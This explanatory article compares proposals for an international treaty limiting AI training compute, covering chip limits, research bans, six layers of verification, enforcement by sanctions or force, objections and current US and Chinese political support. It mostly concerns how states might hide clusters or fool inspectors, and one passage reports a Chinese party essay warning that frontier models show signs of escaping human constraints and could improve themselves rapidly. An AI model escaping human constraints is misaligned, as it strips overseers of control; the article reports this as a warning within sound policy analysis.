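The most unusual part of the MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over unmonitored sites. The draft calls such restrictions normally a bad idea but treats them as necessary because, by an estimate it cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of protection, the authority would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate, reaching a single H100 in about two and a half years.

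Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that intelligence agencies could plausibly track them. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed. The treaty therefore depends on a research ban that is much harder to verify than its limits on chips.

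New chips would go straight from monitored factories to monitored sites, and any factory the authority cannot monitor would have to stop making them. Members' requests to buy AI chips would be approved by default. But purchases of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

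#### States outside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stay out of the agreement. Those countries could still rent monitored chips located in member states, unless members decided to stop that too. Non-members would also face the same threat of sabotage or attack as a member that broke the rules.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a state party. Taiwan has not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under its present diplomatic status, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement that includes the United States.

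A member can leave with a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A state that wants to leave in order to build advanced AI has a strong incentive to ignore this condition. The proposal therefore mentions stronger options, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

### Six layers of verification

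The MIRI draft leaves the details of checking chips to a technical body. Baker and colleagues worked out many of those details for rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. A verifier has to check declarations, rule out undeclared work, confirm that the declared work obeyed the rules, and confirm that no clusters are hidden. A cheater will target the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others adds little.

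Their answer is six layers, each of which could in principle do the whole job.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of what it ran | Insecure hardware, and disguised models or data |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declaration | Nobody can yet prove from this data that only declared work ran |
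| Physical sensors | Power and other readings reveal activity that declared work doesn't explain, while a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Forged code and data, and poor predictions of how much power a job should use |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | The state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors notice inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie convincingly |
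| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers based on people need the least preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people it would be 26%, and lower still if a government chose them for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect the number of people involved to fall as AI takes over engineering work.

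Secure chips would reveal the most but may be the hardest to obtain. Owners might have to replace existing hardware if its security proved too easy to break. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia was estimated to have shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but the most revealing taps would require changes to the surrounding networking equipment, and precise measurement might require a sensor for every chip.

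The six layers support one another, since tampering with a chip usually takes several people, any of whom might reveal it. But the layers are not fully independent. If the trusted cluster uses the same kind of chip as the suspect data centre, a backdoor planted by the manufacturer could compromise both.

Baker and colleagues give no timeline for these measures. They say governments could get some assurance from whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, while the technical layers first need research, pilot projects and attempts by skilled attackers to break them. The MIRI draft relies on an earlier estimate of two to five years for on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state afraid of being caught, and it reports no significant progress in the year or more after that estimate appeared. Because of these lead times, Scher and Thiergart want work on trusted data centres and the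 tracking of existing chips to start early. An agreement signed in early 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors and informants until at least 2029.

Funding has been small for such a large task. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs, tamper-resistant devices that check or restrict a chip's work, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms. At $30,000 a chip, the maximum total of $14.1 million would buy about 470 H100s.

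Harack and colleagues' design has much in common with these layers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it adds factory inspections, approval before training and licences in firmware, but leaves out re-running declared work. Baker and colleagues credit it with one way to protect trade secrets, which is to physically isolate volunteer auditors. Human auditors can follow up suspicions that a fixed computer test would miss, but they remember what they have seen. Isolation would prevent them from passing on secrets, but it would be a considerable hardship for them.

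### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Most of the procedures in these proposals have a precedent in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were located under the 1991 START treaty, and hundreds of inspections followed in its first few years. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. States have also used numerical limits before, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974.

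A chip register is also a close equivalent of nuclear material accounting. An inspector can start with a country's stock of plutonium, add what it produces, subtract what it uses and check whether any is missing. Inspectors can count chips in the same way if a chip is removed from the register only when its destruction is certified. But they also have to account for how each chip's time was used, which they can't measure afterwards as they can weigh plutonium, so they need a record made at the time.

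The comparison fails more seriously once a model exists, because a thief can make unlimited copies of stolen weights but not of a stolen bomb. The MIRI draft therefore tries to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. It acknowledges that if such a model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor everything people did with it, which would be more intrusive and might not be possible.

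Nuclear inspectors also rarely need to see a company's most valuable trade secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a company that wants to train a medium-sized model has to show its code and data to officials from an authority led by its government's main rival, either alone or jointly with its own government. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they can still remember the ideas they see.

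Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could prevent a particular capability indefinitely. They would use verification to ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. The MIRI drafters doubt that defences can keep up, so they also want to restrict research. If Baker and colleagues are right, an agreement needs to last only a few years and probably doesn't need to restrict research.

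The nuclear record is also discouraging by MIRI's own standard. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived these four failures, but the drafters believe that it would not survive even one superintelligence. They acknowledge that precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

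The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent against the proposed threshold. It covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A compute treaty on the same principle would ban only training runs that could be detected, which at present means runs closer to 10²⁶ FLOP than 10²⁴.

### What happens after a breach

If the United States suspects that a warehouse in another member state contains a hidden cluster, the MIRI draft provides for increasingly severe steps, and different bodies decide on them.

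| Step | Conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days | Any member |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in each country | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Penalties, such as extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | The council must first find a violation | Executive Council, by consensus |
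| "Protective actions", such as sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Credible evidence, proportionate force and a public statement of aims | Any member, with a council review afterwards |

While inspectors wait for access to a warehouse, officials can watch it and search anyone who leaves. Except in an emergency, a state should try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. Any attack must end once the threat has gone, and other members promise not to retaliate.

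Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China. Since it would act by consensus, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, so no single country can block it. In a serious dispute under the MIRI draft, each country would have to choose between doing nothing and acting alone. Their own intelligence agencies would matter more than the inspectors, and the draft requires the authority to share everything it learns with both countries.

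The procedure may also be too slow. An explanation and an inspection together could take six days, even if the council agreed at once. On the drafters' assumptions, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors might arrive in time. But 10,000 H100s would take little more than one day. Inspectors would arrive too late to prevent that run, although the procedure might still stop the state from using the model or training a bigger one.

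Ambiguous evidence will be more common than proof. Baker and colleagues suggest several steps before any penalty. The verifier could ask for clarification, then inspect more chips at the suspect site or interview more of its staff. It could then request access that the agreement normally rules out, first for the suspected country's own employees and, if necessary, for foreign inspectors who would read the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the clusters be switched off during the investigation. A shutdown would lose an innocent operator a lot of money, so a state could do real damage by making false accusations.

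The verifier also has to work out who is responsible for a violation. If a company in Malaysia trains a forbidden model on rented chips, the customer, the cloud company and the government may all deny knowing about it. Baker and colleagues would require each of them to report violations promptly. A government that reports the run first is probably not responsible for it, while one that should have noticed the run but stayed silent comes under suspicion.

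The MIRI draft cites two precedents for the use of force: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war. A promise not to treat such a strike as aggression would offer little protection once it had happened. The threat of force is therefore credible against smaller states but weak against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build advanced AI. The draft also bases pre-emptive attacks on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many lawyers limit to cases where an armed attack has happened or is imminent.

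Milder responses may be more useful between great powers. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of shared benefits and reciprocal non-compliance, in which a state answers a violation by resuming the work the agreement forbids. Reciprocal non-compliance needs no court or council, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to stop. It therefore works only while both sides fear the race more than they expect to gain from it.

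### Objections

#### Sovereignty

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for every member by agreeing between themselves. Other states could make recommendations, which the council could reject. MIRI argues that a small council can act quickly, that it can admit more members, and that countries which join keep access to AI chips. But it is hard to see why India or France would accept rules that two other governments could rewrite at will. A larger council with majority voting would treat them better, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted on national security.

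Baker and colleagues also consider an independent inspectorate, which they think states might trust more readily than inspectors from a rival power. But it would take longer to set up and would lack access to a major state's intelligence. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

#### Concentrated power

A government that knows where all the chips are and what every leading AI researcher is doing could abuse that knowledge. The MIRI drafters accept this, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. This argument persuades only people who already think superintelligence is fairly near, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

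Baker and colleagues would reduce the danger by monitoring only uses of thousands of chips and by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would largely remove the first safeguard. It would not affect hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but it would cover many universities and small companies.

#### Lost benefits

A long halt would also delay any benefits of more capable models and cost the industry and its investors a great deal. The drafters reply that people could keep using existing models, and that specialised work on drugs, materials and climate would remain legal. They think faster progress doesn't justify a 10% chance of human extinction, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Someone who puts the risk at one in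 ten thousand could accept all their reasoning about verification and still reject the treaty.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would leave almost all current development legal, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to monitor than under a lower limit. However, it would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

### Current political support

When they published the draft in November 2025, the MIRI researchers wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Baker and colleagues had observed a few months earlier that lawmakers in the United States and China were backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

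The United States and China have reached one relevant understanding, in 2024, on limiting AI's control over nuclear weapons. It concerns how each country commands its own forces, which is far less intrusive than admitting foreign inspectors to data centres. Their disagreement over chips has since grown. The United States introduced new restrictions in November 2026, and China has protested against the plans to track chips.

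Official language in China has nevertheless changed. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026). The essay is good evidence that the subject is respectable within the party, but not that Beijing would accept American inspectors. China is also behind in chips, which gives it other reasons to favour limits on the leading country.

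In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported in early December that Sanders had called AI a national emergency and again urged a ban. The bill has not become law, and it would bind only the United States. The MIRI drafters estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

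A shock could change this quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI or a narrowly avoided disaster might lead even rivals to cooperate, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments would then have to use whatever verification methods were ready.

The MIRI draft also describes a slower route, which starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state and limited disclosure about chips. The two countries would then set up secure lines between their AI officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres every year and notify each other before very large training runs. Limits and inspections would come only after that. Notification needs no new hardware, and each country's intelligence agencies could check many of the notices against what they already know about the other's largest sites.
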